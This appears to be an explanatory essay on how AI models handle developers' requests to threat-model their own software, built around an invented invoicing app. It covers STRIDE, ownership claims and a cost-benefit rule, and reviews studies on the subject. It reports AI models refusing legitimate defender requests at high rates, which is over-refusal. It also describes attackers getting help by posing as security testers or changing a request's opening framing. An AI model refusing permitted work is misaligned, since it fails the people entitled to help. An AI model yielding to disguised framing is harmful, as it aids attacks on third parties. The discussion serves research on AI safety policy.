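# How an AI assistant should respond when a developer asks for a threat model of their own product

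## What the developer is asking for

Threat modelling means working out what a software system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what its makers should do about it. The written result is a threat model. Microsoft engineers developed one of its early structured forms in the late 1990s, and the practice has since become a normal part of designing software. Developers now also ask AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, to do it with them. Unlike a colleague, the assistant usually cannot check that the software belongs to the person asking, and a description of its weaknesses could also help someone who wants to break into it.

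In an invented example, a developer has built a small invoicing web app for freelancers, who log in with a password, write invoices and upload files such as receipts. Each invoice has a public share link, which the freelancer's client can open without an account. When the client pays, a payment company sends the app an automatic notification, and the app marks the invoice as paid. An admin page lets the developer view and change every account. The developer describes all this to an assistant and writes, "I built this. Where could it be attacked?"

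The developer probably needs to know what could go wrong at each point where an outsider can send data to the app or get data out of it, and what to change. Taken literally, the developer is asking only for a list of those points, which together are called the app's attack surface. *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, an archived draft from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives login and file-upload screens as typical examples. The invoicing app has both, plus the share links, the address that receives payment notifications, and the admin page. A list of these would be correct but nearly useless, since the developer already knows the app has them.

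### Four questions and a diagram

Most current methods organise this work around four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack wrote and revised between 2006 and 2014, at first for Microsoft. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that their exact wording matters.

The question "What are we working on?" sets the scope. It was earlier worded "What are you building?" in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the opening of Shostack's textbook. Shostack came to think "building" leads people to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. A developer who added share links last week may get more from an hour spent on share links than from a review of the whole product.

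"What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose so that people who don't know the jargon can answer it. "What are we going to do about it?" is also broad, because fixing a problem is only one option. Shostack lists four: mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. For the invoicing app, the developer could make share links expire (mitigate), remove them (eliminate), live with the risk that a client may forward one (accept), or leave all handling of card numbers to the payment company (transfer, at least in part).

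The last question is "Did we do a good job?" Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, softened it to "a good enough job" in *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of the field's shared principles. Shostack thinks the softer version makes sense for beginners but draws attention away from long-term improvement. Both versions are hard to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admitted in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft's developer magazine, that the field had no established way to measure the quality of a threat model. They added that parts that are safe separately can become unsafe when combined. So a developer can check whether the problems were recorded and fixed, but no threat model proves that an app is secure.

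People usually answer the question about scope by drawing a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: the people and outside services that deal with the system, the processes that do the work, the stores where data rests, and the flows that carry data between them. For threat modelling, Hernan and colleagues add trust boundaries, which are dotted lines between the parts a designer trusts and the parts they do not. In the invoicing app, the freelancers, their clients and the payment company are outside the main boundary, and the app, its database and its folder of uploaded files are inside. A second boundary separates ordinary accounts from the admin page.

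Drawing the diagram can reveal parts of the system that the description left out. Hernan and colleagues work through a system that collects accounting files from a sales force, and their first diagram contains a database that nobody reads. The customer had never mentioned a reader, but somebody must read the data, so that person belongs in the diagram. The same check on the invoicing app raises the question of who reads the uploaded receipts. If the developer opens them from the admin page, files from strangers reach the most powerful account in the system, by a path the developer's description did not mention. Hernan and colleagues also draw everything on the user's side as an outside party, because an attacker doesn't have to use the designer's software. The invoicing app therefore cannot assume that a request came from one of its pages.

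### STRIDE, applied to the invoicing app

Once they have a diagram, many teams look for what can go wrong using a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. It comes from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft's product teams. Hernan and colleagues later paired each kind of threat with the security property it damages. The table lists these pairs, each with an example threat to the invoicing app and a design change that deals with it.

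| Kind of threat (property at stake) | In the invoicing app | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else (authentication) | A stranger sends a false payment notification, and the app marks an unpaid invoice as paid. | Accept a notification only if it carries the payment company's valid digital signature. |
| Tampering: changing data without permission (integrity) | The app takes the invoice total from the user's browser, where the user can alter it. | Calculate the total on the server. |
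| Repudiation: doing something and denying it (non-repudiation) | A freelancer changes the bank details on an invoice and later denies it. | Keep a log of who changed what and when, which users cannot edit. |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people (confidentiality) | Strangers guess share links, or old links keep working for years. | Use long random links that expire and that the freelancer can cancel. |
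| Denial of service: making the system unusable (availability) | One account uploads so many files that nobody else can save an invoice. | Limit file size and storage for each account. |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have (authorisation) | The app hides the admin page from ordinary users but does not check who requests it. | Check for admin rights on the server at every request. |

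The full method applies the list to each element of the diagram. Processes face all six kinds of threat. Data stores and data flows face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties face spoofing and repudiation. Some threats fit two categories (the false payment notification is arguably tampering as well), and Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry about the labels.

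STRIDE is good at reminding novices of things they would have forgotten, but it has gaps. Microsoft's current guide for developers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that a team would find only by thinking like an attacker. It can also miss people who do harm while using a product as intended. Shostack, in *Who Are “We”?*, mentions spammers and phishers, who break none of the traditional rules of computer security. A fraudster could open a genuine account on the invoicing app and send false invoices to strangers, and a developer working through STRIDE's six categories might never think of it.

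### Five requests that sound alike

An assistant could also read the developer's sentence as a request for something other than a threat model. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as something undesirable that might happen to a system, a vulnerability as the characteristic that makes it possible, and an attack as an action that exploits the vulnerability. Five different requests fall along the range from threat to vulnerability to attack.

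A threat model of a design needs only a description of the system. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, began offering automatic threat models in June 2026. According to its documentation, the tool accepts design documents, source code or both. A threat model gives the defender a view of the whole system, with fixes, possibly before any code exists. An attacker who read it would have a list of places worth trying but wouldn't know whether any of them was open. For example, "Strangers might guess the share links" belongs in the threat model of almost any app with share links, whether or not that app's links are guessable.

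A search for flaws in code needs the code itself and produces specific findings, such as a missing check in a particular function. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that scans code repositories by first building a threat model, which the developer can edit, and then using it to guide the search for flaws. Places where users can upload data are a typical example of what such a threat model identifies, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*. From the search findings, a defender learns which lines to change, and an attacker learns considerably more than from a threat model if the same code runs on a site they can reach.

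Proving that a suspected flaw is real usually requires a copy of the app running in isolation. Code searches raise false alarms, and proof saves defenders from chasing them, but it saves attackers time too. AWS (2026) sells this as a separate step in its Continuum service, with "reproducible proof in an isolated sandbox", and OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation also separates finding likely flaws from validating them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that validation sometimes also produces a working proof of concept, which is close to the next thing on the line.

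An exploit is code or steps that use a weakness to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Many proofs of concept are small exploits by that definition, so the line between a request for a proof of concept and a request for an exploit is blurred. In practice, a proof of concept only has to make a test copy misbehave in a harmless way. A finished exploit has to achieve something against a real installation, which requires knowing how the owner set it up. Turning a proof of concept into a finished exploit is most of an attacker's remaining work, but a defender can usually repair the flaw with the proof alone. A finished exploit may still help the defender test whether the monitoring would notice an attack.

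A penetration test, which is a test of a running site, requires the site's address and permission from someone entitled to give it. Without that permission, the test is an attack. To run one, the assistant has to act on a system as well as answer a question. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an AWS agent that plans its attacks from design documents and source code and changes course as it discovers new addresses and credentials. Such a test can reveal problems that the documents don't show, such as a forgotten page or a wrong setting on the live server.

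The developer of the invoicing app has asked for the first of these five things, a threat model, and has supplied what it requires. They may well ask for others later. Microsoft's guide treats a threat model as a starting point for a test plan, so a follow-up question about testing doesn't suggest bad faith. The assistant should still judge each request separately. It can vary how much detail it gives, and its provider can reserve the riskier kinds of help for users it has vetted.

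### Ordinary work

Asking for a threat model is ordinary. The Threat Modeling Manifesto answers the question of who should make one with "You. Everyone." OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* gives the main aim as fixing weaknesses before malicious people can exploit them. Regulators have started to expect the work too. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, note that medical device makers already give threat models to US regulators as part of the approval process. They also note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a cybersecurity risk assessment in the technical documentation of many products from late 2027, and they consider a threat model an essential part of that assessment.

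A developer at Okta, a company that sells login software, has described using Claude, an AI model, to threat-model a form of single sign-on (one login for many services) that uses a private key to confirm details of the user's computer. The developer gave Claude the architecture document, the specifications for Windows and macOS, and a finished threat model for the Windows version, then asked for a STRIDE threat model of the macOS version, with two diagrams and suggested fixes.

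Claude returned about 20 threats. The developer compared the result to the work of "a clever 12-year-old with an interest in cybersecurity". The diagrams were decent first drafts, and the threats to the private key and to data in transit were sound. Other items were wrong, such as repeated warnings that a session identifier might leak. The identifier wasn't secret, but nobody had told Claude that. Claude also listed threats to passwords in a process that didn't use any. The developer spent several hours editing the draft and took it to a workshop of experienced colleagues, then asked Claude to look for gaps. Most of the second list was irrelevant too, but it included a threat that the developer had missed. The team had protected one component well, so the developer had never considered what would happen if that protection failed.

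This is one account, from a company with security experts on hand. The model was probably weaker than the ones developers use today, because Okta was still building the feature and has since listed it among its launches from May 2026 onwards. The error about the session identifier still seems instructive, since it came more from missing context than from missing skill. An assistant that threat-models the invoicing app from five sentences has far less context than Claude had at Okta, so it should state its assumptions about the app or ask the developer about them.

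The invoicing developer also has no workshop to catch mistakes. In a 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, Shostack examined a threat model that Claude had written for a sample program and called it bad, but credible enough to satisfy a non-expert. One complaint was that the answer began with assets and attackers. That is partly a dispute within the profession, since Microsoft's guide also has teams list assets early. The more serious complaint was that the list of assets mixed up targets, methods of attack and consequences, which makes the list hard for a developer to act on.

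### Why it is still dual-use

A threat model is dual-use, meaning it can help people defend a system or attack it. Kohnfelder and Shostack respond to the usual objection that publishing one gives attackers a roadmap. They say that a threat model describes how a product's makers have secured it, and that if publishing it would help attackers, the cause is probably a real weakness that needs fixing anyway. They concede that any disclosure about a product may help attackers a little, but argue that it helps everyone else far more. They add that secrecy would not stop a determined enemy, citing Natanz, the secret Iranian nuclear site that the Stuxnet malware reached.

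I'd be a poor guide

 to this argument if I left it there, because it concerns a threat model that the owner has reviewed and whose threats the owner has mostly dealt with. The invoicing developer is asking at an earlier stage, when nobody has fixed anything. Real weaknesses are likely at that point: in Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), an employee who had spent about nine months building threat models with customers reported finding insecure design in every single engagement. A first draft is therefore more useful to an attacker than the published documents that Kohnfelder and Shostack have in mind. Natanz is also a weak example for a small web app. It shows that well-resourced attackers draw their own roadmaps, and says little about a casual one who would be glad of a list.

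Two things limit the danger. First, attackers and defenders need different amounts of the answer. Shostack points out in *Who Are “We”?* that an attacker may be satisfied with a single bug, while the people who create a system have to secure all of it. Much of the value of a broad list with fixes comes from its completeness, which helps the creator but is of little use to an attacker. Second, the quality of a threat model depends on the information used to build it. Creators can draw on documents, source code and conversations with whoever made the decisions, while outsiders mostly start from what they can observe.

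For the invoicing app, however, that second limit is weaker than it sounds. The developer's message contains no code or design documents, so someone who had only signed up for an account could describe the login form, uploads, share links and payment notifications in much the same words, guess that an admin page exists, and receive much the same list.

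## What an ownership claim proves and when it matters

An outsider who describes the app would have to invent only one part of the developer's message, the claim "I built this". Even when that claim is true, the person may have no right to touch the copy now running, because people build apps for employers and clients and then leave.

### Five claims in one sentence

An assistant that accepts "this is my product" usually accepts claims about five things: the user's identity, their ownership of the software, their authorisation to test it from someone entitled to give it, what they will do with the answer, and where the software runs, which might be a laptop, a test server or the live site that customers use. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

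| Claim | What could confirm it | What a chat assistant can see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identity document, or a work email address that the provider has tested | Whatever the provider passes on about the account, otherwise a name that the user typed |
| Ownership | A contract or company records; control of the app's domain name or code repository is weaker evidence | Pasted code and documents, which show only that the user has them |
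| Authorisation | A signed agreement that names systems and dates, or a company's public rules for outside testers | A pasted letter that it cannot authenticate; public rules, if it can browse the web |
| Purpose | Nothing in advance, only what the user does later | The kind of help the user wants, such as fixes or working attack code |
| Location | Server settings, or a test copy that the assistant's own tools started | In plain chat, nothing; with tools, the environment it works in, though perhaps not everything that environment connects to |

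The right-hand column contains little, and sometimes the assistant has even less. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, acknowledges one such case. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, the model cannot determine whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that user sees.

If an assistant has tools and works inside the developer's code repository, it can tell that the user is able to change the code, and it can read a history of past changes with names attached. This is harder to fake than a written claim of ownership, but it is still weak evidence, because anyone who copies a repository usually copies its history too.

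Believing a false claim about location also does more harm when the assistant has tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the newest version of the spec that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when someone describes the task as a simulation. A developer who writes "this is only the test copy" may believe it and be wrong, for example because the test copy still sends email to real clients.

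How much the ownership claims matter depends on what the user asks for. A threat model of the invoicing app would be just as appropriate if all five claims were false. A student with an imaginary app could ask for one, and so could a freelancer deciding whether to trust the app with client data. For a request to find flaws in code, it matters whether the user is allowed to have the code. For a request to prove a flaw, it matters where the proof would be run. A penetration test requires authorisation, which owning the product doesn't always provide.

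### Hard cases

Suppose the invoicing app is open source, so its licence lets anyone read, change and run the code. Ownership then hardly matters for a code review. A stranger can install a copy on a laptop and test it for flaws, and many maintainers welcome this. But the licence doesn't give permission to test copies that other people run. If four hundred small firms have installed the app, a flaw that works on the laptop may work against all of them.

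Leaked code looks the same in a chat window as code that the user wrote. A copyright notice naming a company might make the assistant suspicious, but employees and contractors routinely paste code with such notices. Having the code therefore proves little. An intruder who has the code would find the answer more useful, but the real owner of leaked code has an unusually urgent reason to ask for the same review.

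A former employee can truthfully say "I built this." They can name the functions and explain why the upload folder is where it is, and an assistant might take that knowledge as a sign of good faith. But their permission to test the system normally ended with the job. That lapse matters a good deal if they ask for a working exploit. It hardly matters for a threat model, since someone who built the app already knows its weak spots better than the assistant does.

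A contractor may be in the reverse position, with permission to test the product but no ownership of it. That permission can be narrow. A contractor hired to test the share links during two weeks in March has no right to test the admin page, or to test anything in April. A contract only to build the app may not mention testing at all.

The invoicing developer's situation is probably the most common hard case. They own the code, but the app runs on a hosting company's machines, which other customers may share. Hosting companies set their own rules on what customers may test, so the developer has to read those rules before testing the live site. The developer can send fake payment notifications to a test copy of the app, but owning the app doesn't give them permission to probe the payment company's servers. The live database also contains the invoices of freelancers and clients who never agreed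 to a test.

Providers sometimes explicitly distinguish approval of a person from permission to work on a particular system. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes special access for "approved defenders" to use in "explicitly authorized engagements", so a defender who has passed the company's vetting still needs permission for each system.

### What the claim is worth in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people send the invoicing developer's message or something close to it, and 10 of them are malicious. (The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning.) If 70% of both the honest and the malicious senders write "I built this", then 693 honest people and 7 malicious ones make the claim. The malicious share is 1% among the 700 who make the claim and 1% among the 300 who don't, the same as among all 1,000 senders.

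An assistant that believes the claim will therefore be dealing with an honest person 99% of the time. It would have been right just as often if nobody had claimed anything. The claim is useful as evidence only if honest and dishonest people make it at different rates, which is unlikely when it is so easy to type. Dishonest people could even make it more often, because honest developers often don't think to mention that their software is theirs, while someone with a cover story has a reason to start with it.

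Suppose the developer adds a check that 80% of honest senders and 2% of malicious ones pass. Then 792 of the 990 honest senders pass, along with an average of 0.2 of the 10 malicious ones, or one in every five such groups of 1,000. The malicious share among those who pass is 0.2 divided by 792.2, or about 0.025%. The share was 1% before the check, so it has fallen by a factor of about 40, which is the ratio of the two pass rates.

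That factor depends on the check being hard to fool. If malicious senders could buy stolen accounts and pass 20% of the time, they would make up about 0.25% of those who pass, which is ten times higher than before but still a quarter of their starting share.

The people who fail the check include 198 honest senders and 9.8 malicious ones, so more than 95% of them are honest. Honest senders may have no registered company, or they may not want to hand over a passport for a question about share links. A failed check raises the chance that a sender is malicious from 1% to about 4.7%, which justifies more care with risky requests but is a poor reason to treat anyone as a suspect.

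### When a check is worth having

Whether the assistant needs a check at all depends on what it is about to give away. A simple rule is to help if

(1 − p) · B > p · u · H

Here p is the share of senders who are malicious, B is the benefit of the answer to an honest sender, u is uplift, the added chance that an attacker succeeds because of the answer, and H is the harm from a successful attack. The left side is the answer's expected benefit, and the right side is its expected harm. Multiplying u by H follows *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates an answer's value to an attacker from the same two quantities. Uplift in that paper is also counterfactual, because it takes into account how much expertise the attacker would have needed without the model.

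Suppose B is 1 and H is 1,000, so that one successful attack does a thousand times as much harm as one answer does good. For a general threat model, suppose u is 0.0001, meaning that the answer lets one malicious sender in 10,000 succeed who would otherwise have failed. With p at 1%, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.001, so the assistant should help without checking ownership. The same holds until about 91% of the people asking are malicious.

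For a finished exploit, suppose u is 0.2. The right side is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, which is more than 0.99, so the assistant should decline. If the sender has passed the check, however, p is about 0.00025. The right side falls to about 0.05 and the left side is almost exactly 1, so the assistant should help with the same request.

Adding up benefit minus harm over all 1,000 senders shows what each policy would achieve.

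| Policy | General threat model (u = 0.0001) | Finished exploit (u = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 989 | −1,010 |
| Help only those who pass the check | about 792 | about 752 |
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |

So a single policy for all security requests would do badly on some of them. Requiring a check before giving a threat model would lose 198 units of benefit to prevent slightly less than one unit of harm. Giving out exploits without a check would be worse than refusing everyone. With these numbers, the better choice without a check switches between helping and refusing when u is just under 0.1. A search for flaws in real code could be above or below that threshold, depending on whether the code runs on a site that the sender can reach.

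The rule helps identify what matters, but an assistant couldn't run on it because no one knows p for a question about invoicing software. A single figure for H also hides how much the harm varies between attacks. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the total damage. If H were 100,000, as it might be for software in a hospital, passing the check would no longer justify a finished exploit, since the right side would be about 5. The threat model would still be justified without a check (0.1 against 0.99).

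The rule also applies to only one answer at a time, so an attacker can split a job into many small requests, each with a tiny u, and combine the answers. Linder and colleagues accept that this can defeat their own request-by-request method, and they want additional controls that work across requests. The rule doesn't account for changes in people's behaviour either. If one assistant asks for proof and another doesn't, malicious senders will increasingly use the second, and its p will rise.

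The all-or-nothing choice is artificial too, because an assistant can often leave out the part of an answer that helps an attacker most and keep the fixes. This lowers u a lot and B only a little. The rule also adds up benefits and harms as though they fell on the same people. The invoicing developer gets most of the benefit from a good answer, but a break-in also hurts freelancers and their clients, who had no say in what the assistant told anyone.

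### Should a model listen to what users say about themselves?

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, thinks stated intent deserves very little weight. Its article *Navigating Dual-Use* gives the phrase "In order to test for bugs in my own system" as an example of how easily someone can disguise a harmful request. The invoicing developer's message is almost identical. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had obtained help from its model partly by posing as defensive security testers.

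Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, turned this view into a method. They had security experts label a collection of requests by technical substance alone, ignoring any stated purpose. One of their examples shows why. Two requests both ask a model to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably hold passwords, copy them, and clear the recent logs, and they differ only in how they open. Three leading models refused the request with the openly malicious opening and complied with the other, though the experts judged that complying would carry out core steps of a theft and that legitimate defenders would seldom need this help.

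This is a good argument against giving someone more help because they say something reassuring. It is a weaker argument for ignoring statements altogether, because honest people rarely say something incriminating, such as that they plan to rob somebody. Suppose one of the 10 malicious senders says this, and so does one of the 990 honest senders, who is joking or writing a novel. Then 50% of the people who say it are malicious, compared with 1% of all senders.

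The rule above would still have the assistant provide the threat model at that point, since 0.5 is more than 0.05. Most people would expect it to stop helping someone who has just announced a break-in, even if the help was of little use. The rule doesn't account for that objection, which is about taking part in a wrong and has little to do with how the harms add up. The sender can start again and leave out the confession, but the assistant loses very little by taking the confession seriously the first time.

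Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, studied 2,390 prompts from defenders and want models to be able to act on authorisation. The case for this is strongest when requests are risky, because a tester with a signed contract and an intruder without one may need exactly the same technical help and differ only in whether they have permission. A model that looks only at technical content has to treat them alike, so it will either refuse the tester (a false refusal) or help the intruder (harmful compliance).

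The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Irregular objects to claims that anyone can type, and itself recommends some form of verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity. They still disagree about how the permission should reach the model. OpenAI's Model Spec helps here because it ranks messages by their source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that built the product, and user messages from the person typing. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own. So if a user pastes a letter of authorisation into the chat, the model should weigh it like any other claim, but isn't bound by any instructions in it.

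A firm that runs a code-review tool for its own engineers could use a developer message to tell the model that every user is on the security team. But customers of OpenAI's API also write their own developer messages, so a malicious customer could vouch for themselves. The Model Spec notes that these customers can send any sequence of messages, including replies that the model never wrote. Of the three channels, only system messages are outside the customer's control, and the Model Spec already provides for system messages that adapt the rules to facts about a user, such as age. If models are to act on authorisation for high-risk work, it therefore makes sense for the provider to do its own checks and then vouch for the user. The dispute doesn't need to be resolved for a threat model of an invoicing app, because the assistant should give the same answer whichever side is right.

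### What OpenAI tells its models to assume

OpenAI instructs its models to take users largely at their word. The October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to assume good intentions, to assume that users have the rights to any content they supply, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

Under the assumption about content, the invoicing developer can paste in source code without first proving that it is theirs. This will sometimes benefit a person with leaked code, but the alternative is to question everyone who pastes in code. Nearly all of them have every right to it, and the assistant couldn't check their answers anyway. The assumption covers only the right to share the code with the assistant, not permission to test the server that runs it.

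Some limits apply even when the model believes that a developer owns the product and has good intentions. OpenAI gives some rules what it calls root authority, which means no user or developer can override them, and it says that its models should never be used to help create cyber weapons.

These rules are a year old, and OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements up to 24 November, lists no later revision. The new version arranges the rules around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view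 of what people intend. That fits well with a presumption of good faith that evidence can strengthen or weaken.

Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The three rules on trusting users therefore probably survive in substance, but anyone who needs their exact wording should check the new text. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Ownership claims raise many difficult cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

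The rule against asking about intent still allows the assistant to ask other questions. The same document tells the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. "Do the share links expire?" and "Who opens the uploaded receipts?" are questions about scope. The answers change what goes into the threat model, but the assistant writes one whatever they are. "What do you want this for?" is different when the assistant asks it to decide whether to refuse. Only a benign purpose is an acceptable answer, and a malicious user can claim one as easily as an honest developer can. Asking also delays honest developers and shows malicious users what to write next time.

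Asking "Are you allowed to test this server?" may well stop an honest developer who has never thought about the hosting company's rules, though it won't stop a liar. If the assistant is going to run the test itself, it has to ask about permission, because the permission determines which addresses it can test, on which dates, and with how much traffic. If it is only writing a threat model, it can skip the question and end the reply by advising the developer to read the hosting company's rules before testing the live site, and to use a separate copy with invented invoices where possible.

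## Which context signals should change the answer

The invoicing developer's message usually comes with other material, such as source files, a web address, a week of earlier questions, or instructions from the company whose product the developer is typing into. These are context signals, meaning information about who is asking and what the answer will be used for. The assistant has to decide which of them should change its reply.

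A signal deserves weight if it is hard to fake and if honest and malicious people differ a lot in how often they give it. Some signals have only one of these properties. For example, a confession of bad intent is easy to fake, but malicious people give it much more often than honest people do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Lone criminals with AI help now run campaigns that once took teams of specialists. An account's good record can also mislead. One political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software), so the activity blended in with that of the real customers. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties,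 which companies pay to people who report flaws, from two of the companies they were extorting.

### Seven changes to one message

The table adds one signal at a time to the developer's original message, in rough order of how much each one reveals. The last column is about the threat model the developer asked for. Most of these signals would matter more if the developer had asked for a working exploit.

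| Signal | Hard to fake? | Innocent explanation | Should the threat model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says they want to steal from the app's users. | No, but few people would want to | A joke, or research for a novel | Yes. The assistant should stop. |
| The app belongs to a named competitor. | No, but few people would want to | Choosing a supplier, or connecting two products | Yes. The assistant should explain how such apps ought to work, without guessing at the competitor's weak spots. |
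| The files contradict the description. | A consistent set takes work | A bought template, an employer's code, an old description | In content. The assistant should describe the app in the files and ask about the difference. |
| Earlier messages asked about several kinds of attack. | A new chat removes them | Working through a checklist | Only if the answers add up to something the assistant would have refused. |
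| The company running the product has given the assistant instructions. | For users, yes; for the company, no | Most limits are commercial | The assistant should respect limits. Assurances that users are trusted are unnecessary here. |
| The developer adds the live site's address. | No | People like to show what they have made | No, but the assistant shouldn't test the site. |
| The developer uses words like "payload" and "bypass". | No | It is how the field talks | No. |

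The assistant should distinguish hostile wording from hostile intent. "How would you rob my users?" deserves a full answer because threat modeling requires thinking like an attacker, but "I want to rob my users" states an intent to harm and doesn't deserve one. If the developer then says it was a joke, the assistant can reasonably return to the threat model, since the answer would give an attacker so little help. It should be slower to accept the same explanation before writing an exploit.

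If the product belongs to a named competitor, the answer should change, mainly because a threat model is less beneficial. Half its value is in the fixes, and the competitor isn't there to apply them. A user's claim to work for the named organisation doesn't help much. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they are a Wikipedia security engineer and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test a login page on a Wikipedia test site. The agent refused because it couldn't verify the claim. Jones and colleagues think that was right if the user was malicious, but point out that an agent that refused every such request would be useless to security professionals. They propose that agents always refuse to test government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always agree to test obvious practice targets,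 and decide everything else by context. They admit that most security work falls into the last group, which is also where the invoicing app belongs.

The product's live address matters more when the assistant has tools. The assistant could read the site's public pages, as any visitor might, to correct its diagram of the system. But sending test input to the upload form would be a penetration test, which requires authorisation.

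When the files contradict the developer's description, the contradiction matters more if it affects how much harm a mistake could do than if it only affects who owns the code. A stranger's name in the code hardly matters for a threat model. But if the settings show 40,000 customers for what the developer described as a hobby project, the assistant should put more effort into the threats that affect those customers and be more careful with anything it runs.

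The assistant should give the company's instructions more weight when they restrict what it can do than when they vouch for the company, since a malicious company could vouch for itself. If a bank's help assistant is told to discuss only bank accounts, it should tell the invoicing developer that it can't help with software there, without implying that anything is wrong with the question.

### The Scale AI study

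Security vocabulary should make no difference, but models haven't always behaved that way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 291 of them.

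| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| By model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, Llama 3.3 70B 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary / without it | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With an authorisation statement / without one | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| Attack vocabulary with an authorisation statement / without one | 50.0% / 28.7% |
| By task | Tightening a system's settings 43.8%, analysing malicious software 34.3%, assessing vulnerabilities 22.7%, responding to incidents 18.9%, analysing logs 0% |

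Surprisingly, students who said they were authorised were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such statements with people who make them falsely. To test whether the statements themselves were causing the extra refusals, the researchers had a model reword requests to remove them while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

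Campbell and colleagues also tested what best predicts a refusal. They turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and trained a classifier on the embeddings. It scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or an authorisation statement scored 0.572. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, 32.7% of their ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to something harmful, without reasoning about intent or authorisation.

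That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers labelled everything by matching words. Their authorisation signals include "our network" and "competition", so a student could be counted as claiming authorisation without having done so. Their refusal phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malicious software might easily contain. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the word matching had marked 50%. The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones, and the inflation may be worst for the tasks at the top of the list.

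Some of the samples are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 attack words, and that those requests account for roughly one in eight refusals. Attack words therefore can't explain most of the refusals, and a classifier that relied on them was bound to score badly. The percentages also imply that the 50.0% refusal rate represents about five refusals out of ten requests.

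Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when their request sounded bad, in which case the riskier request would cause both the explanation and the refusal. The rewording test is meant to rule this out but only partly does. The fall to 13.7% amounts to about ten requests. The researchers describe rewording refused requests, some of which would probably have succeeded if resubmitted unchanged, but they report no such comparison. In the one example they print, the new version still gives a benign purpose, only in vaguer terms. The embeddings capture a request's topic and how dangerous the task is along with everything else, so a good score doesn't show which of these affected the models' responses.

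Finally, the study contains no malicious requests. A model that helped everyone with everything would have had a perfect score, so Llama's 6.6% may reflect good judgement or a lack of it. Given these limits, the study shows only that saying "I'm authorised" did not visibly help users of these three models. It is less certain whether it harmed them.

### Newer models, and the same request with a different opening

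Models released in 2026 seem to refuse harmless questions much less. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. Experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk, and the models answered nearly all the benign ones in full. Even after a made-up conversation in which the assistant had refused the same benign question twice, they answered 397 times out of 400.

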